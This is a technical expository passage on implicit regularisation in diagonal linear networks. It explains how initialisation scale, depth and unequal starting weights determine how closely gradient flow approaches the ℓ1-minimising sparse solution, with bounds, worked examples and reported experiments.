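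4 Σᵢ √(xᵢ² + 4α²) aᵢa′ᵢ.

In the *kernel regime*, α is so large that this kernel stays almost constant. If α = 100 and a coefficient grows from 0 to 1, the square root rises only from 200 to 200.0025. All coefficients then have practically the same step size throughout training, as in ordinary regression, so training reaches the ℓ2 solution. In the *rich regime*, α is small and the kernel changes a lot. With α = 0.0001, the square root rises from 0.0002 to 1 for a feature that training uses, and stays near 0.0002 for one whose coefficient stays near zero.

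In this model, training changes the weight on each column of A but leaves the columns fixed. It can therefore select among the given features but cannot create new ones, although researchers often describe the rich regime as feature learning.

Whether α counts as large or small depends on the coefficients. Multiplying both the outcomes and α by 100 only multiplies the final solution by 100. The size of α also affects prediction on new data. Woodworth and colleagues note that for Gaussian data with few relevant features, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 solutions both fit the training data perfectly, but the ℓ2 solution needs on the order of d examples to predict well, far more than the ℓ1 solution.

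At depth 1, x = u − v, so du/dt = −g, dv/dt = g and dx/dt = −2g. This is ordinary gradient flow at twice the speed. It starts from x = 0 for every α, so it always ends at the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm rather than favouring a small ℓ1 norm. Networks of depth 1 and depth 2 can represent exactly the same linear models, so the difference between the solutions they reach comes entirely from the parametrisation.

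### Three or more factors

At greater depth the weight equation becomes duᵢ/dt = −Duᵢ^(D−1)gᵢ, so even the relative growth rate of a weight rises with its size. The solution is a power instead of an exponential:

uᵢ^(−(D−2)) = α^(−(D−2)/D) + D(D−2)∫gᵢ dt,

and vᵢ satisfies the same equation with a minus sign before the integral. After rescaling the accumulated error ν to absorb the constants, we get x = α h_D(Aᵀν), with

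h_D(z) = (1 − z)^(−D/(D−2)) − (1 + z)^(−D/(D−2)).

This function rises from −∞ at z = −1 to +∞ at z = 1. However large the coefficients become, every entry of Aᵀν therefore stays between −1 and 1. The potential again comes from inverting the formula and integrating:

Q_α(x) = α Σᵢ q_D(xᵢ/α), where q_D(s) = ∫₀ˢ h_D⁻¹(r) dr.

The inverse of h_D has no simple formula, but its behaviour for very small and very large inputs is easy to find. The table gives the slope of the potential for a single positive coefficient x. A slope proportional to x means the potential is quadratic, which corresponds to the ℓ2 norm, and a constant slope corresponds to the ℓ1 norm.

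| Depth | Slope of the potential | x far below α | x far above α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | x | x |
| 2 | arsinh(x/2α) | x/(2α) | log(x/α), nearly constant relative to its size |
| D ≥ 3 | h_D⁻¹(x/α) | (D−2)x/(2Dα) | close to 1 |

At D = 3, for instance, the slope is about 0.9 when x is a thousand times α and 0.99 when x is a million times α.

The small-scale limit is still the ℓ1 norm because of the bound on Aᵀν. If a coefficient xᵢ stays away from zero as α shrinks, |xᵢ|/α tends to infinity and the corresponding entry of Aᵀν tends to 1 or −1, depending on the coefficient's sign. All other entries remain between −1 and 1. These are the optimality conditions for basis pursuit, and they closely match the dual certificate from the previous section, which requires the other entries to be strictly inside that range. In the limit, the rescaled sum of the training errors therefore proves that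 the solution has the smallest ℓ1 norm. The same holds at depth 2 if we divide ν by log(1/α), although depth changes how quickly the solution approaches this limit.

### Explicit weight penalties

Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. At depth 3 or more, it favours a different norm than starting from small weights does.

Suppose a coefficient x is the product of D weights w₁, …, w_D. The arithmetic mean of their squares is at least the geometric mean, so

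(w₁² + … + w_D²)/D ≥ |x|^(2/D),

with equality when all the weights have the same magnitude. Minimising the penalty for given coefficients therefore leaves Σ|xᵢ|^(2/D), a power of the 2/D quasi-norm. (It is not a true norm for D ≥ 3, because it violates the triangle inequality.) Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Weight Factorization*, prove that the penalty on the weights and the corresponding penalty on the coefficients give the same local and global minima. Their result also covers nonlinear networks whose weights one replaces by such products. At depth 2 the penalty is the ℓ1 norm, and linear regression with this penalty is the well-known lasso.

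At depth 3, the weight penalty is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values raised to the power 2/3, so small coefficients add relatively more to it than they do to the ℓ1 norm. Take the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), with outcomes y = (0.4, 0.4). The solution (0.4, 0.4, 0) has ℓ1 norm 0.8, and the sparser solution (0, 0, 1) has ℓ1 norm 1, because the third column is short and needs a larger coefficient. Gradient flow from small equal weights approaches the two-feature solution at every depth from 2 upwards. But the sum of 2/3 powers is about 1.09 for the two-feature solution and 1 for the one-feature solution, so a very weak weight penalty at depth 3 has its global minimum near the one-feature solution. The two-feature solution is still a local minimum of that sum among perfect fits, so training with the penalty may end near either one.

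Woodworth and colleagues call it surprising that the small-scale limit does not change with depth. If gradient flow found the perfect-fit weights closest to their starting values in Euclidean distance, a start near zero would lead to the weights with the smallest sum of squares, and the limit would be the 2/D quasi-norm, which depends on the depth D. Gradient flow does find the closest solution in ordinary linear regression, but this property does not carry over to models whose predictions depend nonlinearly on the weights. Even at depth 2, where gradient flow and the closest-point rule both lead to the ℓ1 norm as α shrinks, they minimise different functions at any positive α.

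The lasso can set unwanted coefficients to exactly zero, but it generally does not fit the data exactly, because the penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero. Gradient flow on a diagonal network fits the data exactly but usually leaves small nonzero coefficients on the unwanted features. Kolb and colleagues recommend the factorised penalty for training sparse neural networks because it is smooth, whereas the ℓ1 norm has a kink at zero that makes stochastic gradient descent oscillate. In their experiments, factorised networks achieved better trade-offs between sparsity and accuracy than networks with a direct ℓ1 penalty.

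### What the derivation assumes

Besides gradient flow, the derivation assumes square loss, a fixed data matrix, convergence to zero error and balanced starting weights.

Square loss matters mainly because its minimum lies at finite coefficients. If a linear rule separates the classes perfectly, the logistic loss, which is standard for classification, keeps falling as the coefficients grow, so it has no minimum at finite coefficients. Woodworth and colleagues note that the bias in that case corresponds to the 2/D quasi-norm.

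The argument needs the data matrix A to stay fixed so that Aᵀ can be taken outside the integral. In a network that learns its own features, the equivalent of A changes during training, so the argument fails. Matt and Stöger point out that the equivalence with mirror flow already fails in general for products of full matrices.

Convergence is the easiest assumption to justify. Woodworth and colleagues assumed it in their theorems, and Li and colleagues later proved it for a class of models that includes this one. If a perfect fit exists, the formula for the Bregman divergence shows why the error tends to zero. The divergence starts at a finite value and cannot become negative, so the integral of the squared error over all of training must be finite. Since the error never rises under gradient flow, it must tend to zero.

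Balance means that the weights within a chain start with equal magnitudes and that all features start at the same scale. At depth 2, small departures from an equal scale matter little. If feature i starts at scale αᵢ, its penalty per unit of coefficient is roughly log(1/αᵢ). Starting one feature at ten times the scale of another lowers its penalty by log 10 ≈ 2.3, which becomes negligible relative to the penalties themselves as both scales shrink. The ratio of the penalties stays away from 1 only if the scales shrink at different rates. For example, if one feature starts at α and another at α², the second feature's penalty is always about twice as large.

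At depth D ≥ 3, even a constant ratio between starting weights affects the solution, however small the weights are. Training still minimises a sum of absolute values, but each feature's term has a penalty factor proportional to its starting weight raised to the power −(D−2). At D = 3, a feature whose weights start twice as large has half the penalty factor.

Unequal weights within a chain complicate the formulas further. *Optimization Insights into Deep Diagonal Linear Networks* (Labarrière, Molinari and colleagues, 2024) shows that the differences between the squared weights in a chain stay constant during training. If each chain has a unique smallest weight at the start, as random weights almost surely do, the coefficients still follow a mirror flow. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for D ≥ 3, the small-scale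 limit of this flow is a weighted ℓ1 norm in which a feature can have different penalty factors for positive and negative coefficients. The penalty factor measures how far the weights must move before the coefficient becomes noticeable.

These penalties can change which features training selects. Zhao and colleagues give an example with rows (1, 0.5, 0.7, 0) and (0.5, 1, 0.1, 0.7) and outcomes (1, 0). The ordinary ℓ1 minimiser is (0, 0, 1.43, −0.20), which uses features 3 and 4. Halving the penalty on feature 1 changes the solution to (1, 0, 0, −0.71), which uses features 1 and 4. In the model x = u³ − v³, doubling the starting weights of feature 1 is enough to cause this switch, and shrinking all the starting weights by the same factor does not reverse it.

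## How small the initialisation must be

In a diagonal linear network of depth 2, the distance between the trained solution and a unique ℓ1 minimiser shrinks like α^(1−ϱ), where α is the initialisation scale and ϱ is the null space constant. Cutting the distance to a tenth requires an α 100 times smaller if ϱ is 0.5, and ten billion times smaller if ϱ is 0.9. Theorists reached this result in stages between 2020 and 2025, and the earlier bounds required far smaller starting weights. The calculations below assume gradient flow, depth 2 and equal starting weights. Deeper networks approach the minimiser faster.

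### Three bounds

Let g be the ℓ1 minimiser and x_α the solution that training reaches from scale α. Woodworth and colleagues proved that the ℓ1 norm of x_α exceeds that of g by at most a fraction ε if

α ≤ exp(−2d/(ε‖g‖₁)).

(A second condition matters only when ‖g‖₁ is large.) For 1,000 features, a minimiser of norm 5 and an excess of 10%, this requires α to be below 10⁻¹⁷⁰⁰, far below the smallest positive number that ordinary floating-point arithmetic can represent. Woodworth and colleagues suggested that the need for such small weights might explain why experimenters had struggled to reach the rich limit in matrix factorisation, a related problem.

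Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2021), in *More is Less*, improved the dependence on the number of features. For equal starting weights and α < ‖g‖₁/(2d), their bound on the relative excess is

ε = log(2d) / log(‖g‖₁/(2dα)).

In the same case, an excess of 10% now requires α to be about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Because α appears inside a logarithm, reducing the excess to 1% still requires a far smaller α, about 10⁻³³³.

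Matt and Stöger credit Wind, Antun and Hansen (2023) with the first bound that is a power of α, though with an unknown exponent. Their own theorem identifies the exponent as 1 − ϱ. If g has k nonzero entries, the smallest of size λ, then

‖x_α − g‖₁ ≤ (d − k)(1 + ϱ̃) λ^ϱ κ^(ϱ⁻) (1 + α²/λ²)^ϱ α^(1−ϱ).

Here κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero entry of g, in absolute value. The constants ϱ̃ and ϱ⁻ are variants of ϱ. The numerator of ϱ̃ is the total change on the support, while that of ϱ⁻ includes only the coefficients that move towards zero. Neither constant affects the power of α.

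Matt and Stöger also proved the first lower bound. When ϱ is positive and α is small enough, at least one unwanted coefficient is no smaller than a constant times α^(1−ϱ), so the exponent is the best possible. They also constructed matrices for which the upper bound becomes exact as α tends to zero.

The three-column example from the section on ℓ1 minimisation shows how much the bounds differ. Its minimiser is (0, 0, 1), with ϱ ≈ 0.707. The table gives the largest α for which each result guarantees an excess norm of at most 10%.

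| Result | Largest α |
|---|---|
| Woodworth and colleagues | 9 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| Chou and colleagues | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Matt and Stöger | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Exact calculation | 5 × 10⁻³ |

For the third row, we use the fact that the excess norm in this example is always 17% of the total error.

### Where the null space constant enters

The proof of the upper bound starts from the fact that x_α minimises the potential H_α among all perfect fits. The slope of H_α at x_α along the null-space vector n = x_α − g is therefore zero:

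Σᵢ nᵢ arsinh((gᵢ + nᵢ)/2α) = 0.

Let S be the support of g. Outside S, g is zero, so the unwanted coefficients are the entries of n themselves. We move the terms for S to the other side and use the fact that arsinh is increasing, which gives

Σ_{i∉S} |nᵢ| arsinh(|nᵢ|/2α) ≤ −Σ_{i∈S} nᵢ arsinh(gᵢ/2α).

Suppose for simplicity that all nonzero entries of g have the same size λ. The right side is then arsinh(λ/2α) times the first-order saving on the support. By the definition of ϱ, this saving is at most ϱ‖n_{Sᶜ}‖₁. On the left, the function s · arsinh(s) is convex, so for a given total the sum is smallest when all unwanted coefficients have the same size. Let a be their average size. Dividing both sides by ‖n_{Sᶜ}‖₁ leaves

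arsinh(a/2α) ≤ ϱ arsinh(λ/2α).

For numbers much larger than α, arsinh(s/2α) is close to log(s/α). The inequality therefore becomes log(a/α) ≤ ϱ log(λ/α), or

a ≤ λ^ϱ α^(1−ϱ).

The constant ϱ appears in the exponent because it multiplies a logarithm. Summing the d − k unwanted coefficients and accounting for the changes on the support gives the full bound. For the lower bound, Matt and Stöger set the slope to zero along a different null-space vector, for which the ratio of the decrease in ℓ1 norm on the support to the increase off it equals ϱ.

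In the three-column example, every perfect fit has the form (t/√2, t/√2, 1 − t), where t is the share of the way from the sparse solution to the dense one. The condition on the slope becomes

√2 arsinh(t/(2√2 α)) = arsinh((1 − t)/2α),

and for small α its solution is close to

t = √2 α^0.293 (1 − t)^0.707.

This gives t ≈ 0.165 at α = 10⁻³ and t ≈ 0.024 at α = 10⁻⁶. Reducing α a thousandfold makes t only about seven times smaller. The total error is 0.398 at α = 10⁻³ and 0.0587 at α = 10⁻⁶. Matt and Stöger's bound gives 0.451 and 0.0597, respectively.

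To bring both unwanted coefficients below 0.001, α must be about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, so each single weight must start near 8 × 10⁻⁶. Weights this small are easy to store, but they take longer to move away from zero during training, which Woodworth and colleagues describe as a tension between generalisation and optimisation. At depth 2 the extra time is modest because the weights grow exponentially at first. The time before a coefficient becomes noticeable is therefore roughly proportional to log(1/α), and reducing α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ about doubles it.

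### Why the exponential and power-law results agree

Woodworth and colleagues also proved that α must sometimes be very small. For H_α to be proportional to the ℓ1 norm on all unit vectors, up to a relative error ε, α must be at most d^(−c/ε) for some constant c.

We can see why by comparing a vector with a single entry of 1 and a vector with d entries of 1/√d. Per unit of ℓ1 norm, the first adds about log(1/α) − 1 to the potential, and the second adds ½ log d less than that. For 1,000 features the difference is about 3.5, and α must be as small as about 10⁻¹⁵⁰ for this to be 1% of the potential.

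For training on a fixed A and y, the minimiser of H_α only needs to lie close to g. H_α need not match the ℓ1 norm everywhere, and can behave quite differently from it on very small coefficients.

However, the exponent 1 − ϱ can be arbitrarily close to zero for an unfavourable problem. Take a single example with two features, whose values are 1 and ϱ, and let the outcome be 1. The ℓ1 minimiser is (1, 0), and its null space constant is ϱ. Training leaves a coefficient of about α^(1−ϱ) on the second feature, and the excess norm is (1 − ϱ) times this coefficient.

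For ϱ = 0.5, the excess is about 0.0005 at α = 10⁻⁶ and a thousand times smaller at α = 10⁻¹². If we choose the worst ϱ for each α, the excess is 0.021 at 10⁻⁶ and still 0.010 at 10⁻¹². This worst case shrinks like 1/log(1/α), as does the bound of Chou and colleagues. A bound that does not depend on ϱ must hold for every ϱ, so it cannot shrink any faster.

With many features, α must also be smaller before the power law appears. When Chou and colleagues ran gradient descent with 1,000 features and 150 Gaussian examples, the excess norm at depth 2 fell only logarithmically as they reduced α from 1 to 10⁻⁶. A likely reason is that the upper bound multiplies α^(1−ϱ) by the number of unwanted features. If ϱ were 0.5, this product would still be about 1 at α = 10⁻⁶, so the small-α formula would not yet apply.

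### Two roles for the null space

The bounds so far measure the distance to the ℓ1 minimiser, which may or may not be the vector that produced the outcomes. Chou and colleagues connect the two with the stable null space property (‖v_S‖₁ ≤ ρ‖v_{Sᶜ}‖₁ on the null space, with ρ < 1). If A has this property and y = Ax, then

‖x_α − x‖₁ ≤ [(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] (ε‖x‖₁ + 2σ_s(x)),

where ε is their bound on the relative excess and σ_s(x), as before, is zero for an s-sparse x. The factor ‖x‖₁ is needed because ε is a relative quantity. It is missing from the version of the theorem in the later survey by Chou and colleagues.

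The proof is short when x is s-sparse with support in S. Let v = x_α − x. Going from x to x_α reduces the ℓ1 norm on S by at most ‖v_S‖₁ and adds ‖v_{Sᶜ}‖₁ elsewhere. The excess norm is therefore at least (1 − ρ)‖v_{Sᶜ}‖₁, while the total error is at most (1 + ρ)‖v_{Sᶜ}‖₁. Dividing the second bound by the first gives the factor (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) in the theorem.

For Gaussian data, this guarantee needs on the order of s log(ed/s) examples, as basis pursuit does. According to Chou and colleagues, earlier guarantees for training such networks needed on the order of s², though they covered gradient descent as well as gradient flow. They also tested gradient descent on problems with 20 features. With starting values of 10⁻⁶ and ten million steps, it recovered sparse vectors about as often as basis pursuit did. Ordinary least squares hardly ever succeeded until there were as many examples as features.

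We can sharpen the recovery theorem by combining it with Matt and Stöger's result. If A has the stable property and x is s-sparse, then x is the ℓ1 minimiser, and ϱ, ϱ̃ and ϱ⁻ are all at most ρ. As long as α is no larger than the smallest nonzero entry of x, their bound then implies

‖x_α − x‖₁ ≤ 2^ρ (1 + ρ) d M^ρ α^(1−ρ),

where M is the largest entry of x in absolute value. For 1,000 features, five true coefficients of 1 and ρ = 0.5, this guarantees a total error below 0.01 once α is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The logarithmic bound guarantees the same accuracy only when α is below 10⁻⁴⁹⁰⁰.

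The null space property ensures that the ℓ1 minimiser is the true vector, if the true vector is sparse enough. The constant ϱ, which also depends on the null space, determines how quickly the result of training approaches the minimiser as α shrinks, whether or not the minimiser is the true vector.

If the ℓ1 minimiser differs from the true vector, smaller starting weights make the result worse. Suppose the true coefficients in the three-column example are (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which corresponds to t = 1. Training from very large weights ends at t = 0.5, halfway between the true vector and the ℓ1 minimiser. Training ends at t = 0.165 for α = 10⁻³ and at t = 0.024 for α = 10⁻⁶, where the coefficients of the two correct features are close to zero.

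### Noise and the number of examples

Matt and Stöger's noise experiment, with 60 examples and five true features among 300, also tests the power law. They computed the ℓ1 minimiser with a convex solver. For twelve values of α from 1 down to 10⁻¹¹, they found the endpoint of training by running mirror descent with the potential H_α until the loss was below 10⁻⁵.

At every noise level from 0% to 40%, the distance to the minimiser eventually fell as a power of α. On logarithmic axes, this decline is a straight line whose slope estimates 1 − ϱ. The line was clearly steeper without noise and nearly flat with it, so they inferred that noise brings ϱ close to 1. One sentence in their paper states the reverse, that ϱ is typically smaller in noisy settings. This is probably a slip, because it contradicts both their measurements and their explanation that noise gives the minimiser a larger support.

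When ϱ is close to 1, a depth-2 network practically cannot reach the ℓ1 minimiser. At ϱ = 0.95, reducing the distance to the minimiser by a factor of 10 requires reducing α by a factor of 10²⁰. With noise, the minimiser is no longer the true vector, so failing to reach it is not entirely a loss. But someone who computes the minimiser cannot expect a depth-2 network to select the same features.

With more training examples, α can be larger. Woodworth and colleagues generated outcomes from a sparse vector, with Gaussian features and a little noise. For each number of examples, they looked for the largest α at which the trained model's error on new data was at most 0.025. When the number of examples was close to the minimum that the ℓ1 minimiser needs to predict well, α had to be extremely small, but with only slightly more examples, a much larger α was enough. They concluded that one should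 use the largest α at which the model still generalises well.

The null space constant ϱ offers an explanation. Each new example that is not a linear combination of the old ones removes a dimension from the null space. If the minimiser stays the same, as it does when there is no noise and the minimiser is the true vector, ϱ becomes a maximum over fewer directions and cannot increase, so the extra example cannot worsen the exponent.

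### Similar features and ties

Strongly correlated features also bring ϱ close to 1, as in the earlier example with columns (1, 0), (r, √(1 − r²)) and (0, 1) and true vector (1, 0, 0). Solving for the endpoint of training at α = 10⁻⁶ gives the following coefficients.

| r | ϱ | Feature 1 (correct) | Feature 2 (similar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
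| 0.999 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

Someone inspecting the trained network at r = 0.9 would select only the first feature, as basis pursuit does in all three cases. At r = 0.999 they would think both features matter, because no reasonable threshold would remove a coefficient of 0.39.

The original definition of ϱ fails when the ℓ1 minimiser is not unique, as with identical columns. Matt and Stöger extend it by letting S contain every feature that any minimiser uses. This is possible because no two minimisers give the same feature opposite signs. The new ϱ is always below 1. It ignores directions from one minimiser to another, since moving along them neither reduces the ℓ1 norm on S nor adds weight outside S.

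For a single training example with feature values 1, 1 and ½ and outcome 1, every vector (b, 1 − b, 0) with b between 0 and 1 is a minimiser. The set S contains the first two features, and ϱ = ½. As α shrinks, training approaches (½, ½, 0), the even split described in the earlier sections. At α = 10⁻⁶ the third coefficient is about 0.0007, close to √(α/2), as expected for an exponent of ½.

In general, Matt and Stöger prove that the distance to the limiting minimiser is at most of order α^(1−ϱ) in this case too. They expect the exponent to be exact but leave the matching lower bound as an open problem.

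## What depth changes

In a diagonal network of depth 3 or more with equal starting weights, the distance to a unique ℓ1 minimiser shrinks in proportion to α. The null space constant ϱ, which sets the exponent at depth 2, affects only the constant in front of α. Deeper networks can therefore start from much larger weights and still end close to the minimiser. But they take longer to move away from zero, and unequal starting weights can lead them to a different solution.

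### From an exponent to a constant

The proof follows the depth-2 argument, with the slope h_D⁻¹(x/α) in place of arsinh(x/2α). Suppose again that all nonzero entries of the minimiser g have the same size λ, and let a be the average size of the unwanted coefficients. The slope condition then gives

h_D⁻¹(a/α) ≤ ϱ h_D⁻¹(λ/α).

Unlike the logarithm at depth 2, this slope never exceeds 1, so the right side is at most ϱ and

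a ≤ α h_D(ϱ).

For a general g with k nonzero entries, Matt and Stöger prove that the total error is at most (d − k)(1 + ϱ̃)h_D(ϱ)α, plus a correction that becomes negligible as α shrinks. They also prove that the largest unwanted coefficient is at least h_D(ϱ)α, up to a similar correction. Unlike at depth 2, the leading constant in these bounds does not depend on the sizes of the coefficients in g. Earlier bounds were of order α^(1−2/D), which is only α^(1/3) at depth 3 (Chou and colleagues), and proportional to α with an unspecified constant (Wind, Antun and Hansen).

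The constant still grows without limit as ϱ approaches 1, but more slowly in deeper networks.

| ϱ | h_D(ϱ) at D = 3 | D = 6 | D → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.7 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.707 | 39.6 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 8,000 | 89 | 19.5 |

The middle row applies to the three-column example, where t measures how far the trained solution lies from the sparse solution (t = 0) towards the dense one (t = 1). At depth 3, t is about 0.029 for α = 10⁻³ and 0.00005 for α = 10⁻⁶. At depth 2, it is 0.165 and 0.024 for the same values of α. Reducing α a thousandfold makes t about 550 times smaller at depth 3, but only seven times smaller at depth 2.

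The difference is larger when two features are nearly identical. In the earlier example with a cosine of 0.999 between the correct feature and a similar one, a depth-2 network trained from α = 10⁻⁶ gives them coefficients of 0.61 and 0.39. A depth-3 network with the same α gives them 0.99 and 0.008, so a reader would select only the correct feature.

With equal starting weights, the limit is the same at every depth of 2 or more, so the null space property and the number of examples it needs also stay the same. If the ℓ1 minimiser is not the true vector, a deeper network still gets closer to the minimiser.

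### Experiments with and without noise

Matt and Stöger compared depths 2, 3, 6 and 9 on their problem with 60 examples and five true features among 300. Without noise, the distance to the ℓ1 minimiser fell in proportion to α at depths 3, 6 and 9, as the theorem predicts. With 10% noise it fell more slowly at every depth, but deeper networks came much closer to the minimiser for the same α. The proportional decline also began at larger values of α.

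The theorem helps explain this last observation. Its correction term shrinks like α^((D−2)/D), which is α^(1/3) at depth 3 and α^(2/3) at depth 6. In the three-column example, the upper bound applies once α is below 4 × 10⁻⁵ at depth 3 and below 0.018 at depth 6.

Noise makes the minimiser differ from the true vector, so Matt and Stöger also measured each solution's distance to the true vector, with 3% noise. Networks of depth 3 or more matched the accuracy of ℓ1 minimisation even with fairly large starting scales, while the depth-2 network was less accurate even at α = 10⁻⁷. In this problem at least, ending far from the minimiser did not reduce the effect of noise on the depth-2 solution.

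These experiments show where training would end, but not how long a network would take to get there.

### Equal α or equal weights

Two networks of different depth can start with the same α or the same weight size, but not both, because each weight starts at ω = α^(1/D). Weights of 0.1, for example, give α = 10⁻² at depth 2 and α = 10⁻⁶ at depth 6. So in a comparison at equal initial weight size, the deeper network also has a much smaller α.

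The table shows t in the three-column example under both comparisons.

| Depth | t at α = 10⁻³ | t at ω = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.165 (ω = 0.03) | 0.288 (α = 10⁻²) |
| 3 | 0.029 (ω = 0.1) | 0.029 (α = 10⁻³) |
| 6 | 0.008 (ω = 0.32) | 0.000008 (α = 10⁻⁶) |

Going from depth 3 to depth 6 reduces t by a factor of less than 4 at equal α, and about 3,500 at equal weight size. Most of the larger reduction comes from α, which is smaller at depth 6 when the weight size is the same. Shrinking the weights at depth 3 could therefore achieve much of this reduction without adding layers.

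Woodworth and colleagues compared networks of different depths at the same starting scale α in a sparse regression simulation. Networks deeper than 2 could predict well from close to the minimum number of examples without extremely small starting weights. Li, Hegde and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison in *Implicit Sparse Regularization*, with 500 noisy examples and five true features among 3,000. Starting from α = 0.002, the depth-2 network failed to recover the true coefficients, while deeper networks succeeded. For a problem of this size and a precision of 0.01, the strictest limit their theorem places on α is about 10⁻²² at every depth, so the support for the claim that deeper networks can start from larger scales comes mainly from the experiment.

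*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) compared networks of different depths whose weights started at the same size. The networks were products of one to four factors, trained without a penalty term to recover five nonzero coefficients among 100. In those with at least two factors, the random starting weights had a typical size of 0.001. For a fixed number of examples, the error fell as factors were added, so deeper networks needed fewer examples. But the products started near 10⁻⁶ at depth 2 and near 10⁻¹² at depth 4, so the experiment does not separate the effect of depth from that of a smaller α.

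The same distinction matters for early stopping, which means ending training before the model fits the noise. Li, Hegde and colleagues prove that the range of suitable stopping times widens with depth when the weight size and step size are equal. They also saw it widen from depth 2 to depth 4 at a fixed α of 10⁻⁵, so the smaller α is not the only cause. Their bound on the final error is the same at every depth, up to a constant, so the theorem does not show that deeper networks are more accurate.

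### How long training takes to leave zero

Near zero, a coefficient's gradient is almost constant, because the model's predictions have hardly changed. Let c be the size of this gradient, which equals the absolute inner product of the feature's column with the outcomes. At depth 2 the coefficient becomes noticeable after a time of about

log(1/α) / (4c).

At depth 3 or more, the flow formula for uᵢ gives a time of about

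ω^(−(D−2)) / (D(D−2)c).

For c = 1 and α = 10⁻⁶, the time is 3.5 at depth 2, 33 at depth 3 and 417 at depth 6. Halving each initial weight adds only about 0.35 to the time at depth 2, but doubles it at depth 3 and multiplies it by 16 at depth 6.

The number of training steps rises even faster, because deeper networks need smaller steps once their coefficients have grown. Li, Hegde and colleagues use a step size proportional to 1/D² in their main simulations. With this step size and α = 10⁻⁶, a coefficient takes roughly 20 times as many steps to leave zero at depth 3 as at depth 2, and 1,100 times as many at depth 6. They too observed that the number of steps rose sharply with depth.

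Notsawo and colleagues saw the same slowdown in their experiments. The error of their deeper networks hardly changed for long periods, then dropped abruptly. At depth 4 the final error sometimes rose with the number of examples, which they attribute to ending the runs too soon. Weights that started too close to zero did not change during training.

A deeper network can start from a larger α, so comparing training times at equal accuracy is fairer. The next table gives the largest α for which both unwanted coefficients in the three-column example fall below 0.001, and the time the correct feature takes to leave zero at that α.

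| Depth | α | ω | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.000008 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.03 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.24 | 6.7 |

The depth-2 network still moves away from zero first, although its weights start thousands of times smaller. With step sizes proportional to 1/D², the depth-3 network needs about four times as many steps as the depth-2 network, and the depth-6 network needs about 20 times as many. In this example, greater depth makes ordinary starting weights sufficient but does not shorten training.

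### Unequal starting weights

The results on α so far assume that all weights start at the same size, but random weights start at different sizes. With these unequal starting sizes, the small-scale limit at depth 3 or more is the weighted ℓ1 norm mentioned earlier. Zhao and colleagues derive its penalty factors from the time each coefficient needs to leave zero.

Take a coefficient that is the product of three weights, with starting values ωa₁, ωa₂ and ωa₃. Let a₃ be the smallest in absolute value, and let a₁ and a₂ have the same sign. Since the differences between the squared weights stay constant, the third weight determines the other two up to sign. The time before the coefficient becomes noticeably positive is then p⁺/(ωc), where

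p⁺ = ∫ dr / [√(r² + a₁² − a₃²) √(r² + a₂² − a₃²)],

with r running from a₃ to infinity. For a negative coefficient the factor is p⁻, the same integral from minus infinity to a₃. Zhao and colleagues describe p⁺ and p⁻ as distances that the coefficient has to travel and c as its speed. At depth D the integrand has D − 1 square roots.

The weighted norm is

R(x) = Σᵢ (pᵢ⁺ xᵢ⁺ + pᵢ⁻ xᵢ⁻),

where xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts of xᵢ. For starting weights of 2ω, 2ω and ω, the factors are p⁺ ≈ 0.60 and p⁻ ≈ 1.21. A negative coefficient costs exactly twice as much as a positive one because the smallest weight must first pass through zero. If the smallest weight starts at −ω instead, the two factors swap.

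At depth 2, the starting direction stops mattering as ω shrinks, so the plain ℓ1 norm still applies to the standard network, where each coefficient is the product of two weights. The coefficients can have different factors in the norm at depth 2 only if the features enter the model differently. For instance, writing one coefficient as 2w₁w₂ instead of w₁w₂ halves its factor.

The weighted norm has its own null space property. Every s-sparse vector is the unique minimiser of R for its outcomes if and only if

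R(−v_S) < R(v_{Sᶜ})

for every nonzero v in the null space and every S with at most s positions. The proof for the ordinary property carries over, because R also satisfies the triangle inequality. The minus sign matters because R can give v_S and −v_S different values.

If each feature has the same factor for both signs, this is the ordinary null space property of the matrix with each column divided by its feature's factor. Random starting weights in a deep network therefore have the same effect as measuring the features in randomly chosen units. Standardising the columns does not remove this effect, because it comes from the weights.

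If a matrix satisfies the null space property with a good margin, the weighted property can hold even when the penalty factors are somewhat unequal. If A has the stable null space property with constant ρ, and the largest penalty factor is q times the smallest, the weighted property holds whenever qρ < 1. The largest factor can therefore be almost twice the smallest at ρ = 0.5, but only about 11% larger at ρ = 0.9.

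In the three-column example, the sparse solution (0, 0, 1) loses to (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) as soon as

p₃⁺ > (p₁⁺ + p₂⁺)/√2.

Suppose every feature starts with weights of size 2ω, 2ω and ω, and only the signs of their products are random. A feature with a positive product has p⁺ ≈ 0.60, and one with a negative product has p⁺ ≈ 1.21. If the third product is negative and the other two are positive, the left side is 1.21 and the right side is 0.86, so training approaches the two-feature solution. This happens for one of the eight possible sign patterns.

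Deeper networks are more sensitive to their starting weights. Even if the weights within each chain are equal, starting the third feature's weights 30% below the others is enough to change the selected features at depth 3, and 9% is enough at depth 6.

Unequal starting weights also affect how training divides a coefficient between two identical columns. If one column's weights start twice as large as the other's, a depth-2 network splits the coefficient 4 to 1, whatever the scale of the starting weights. A depth-3 network puts almost the entire coefficient on the column with the larger weights when the starting weights are small. Its solution is sparser, but which column appears in it depends only on the starting weights.

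In experiments by Notsawo and colleagues, networks with three or four factors recovered the true vector from random starting weights when they had enough examples and training time. But when the margin is small, two runs of a deep network can select different features even though the plain ℓ1 minimiser is unique. Using the model x = u^D − v^D and starting every weight at the same value removes this source of variation.

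## The order in which features are learned

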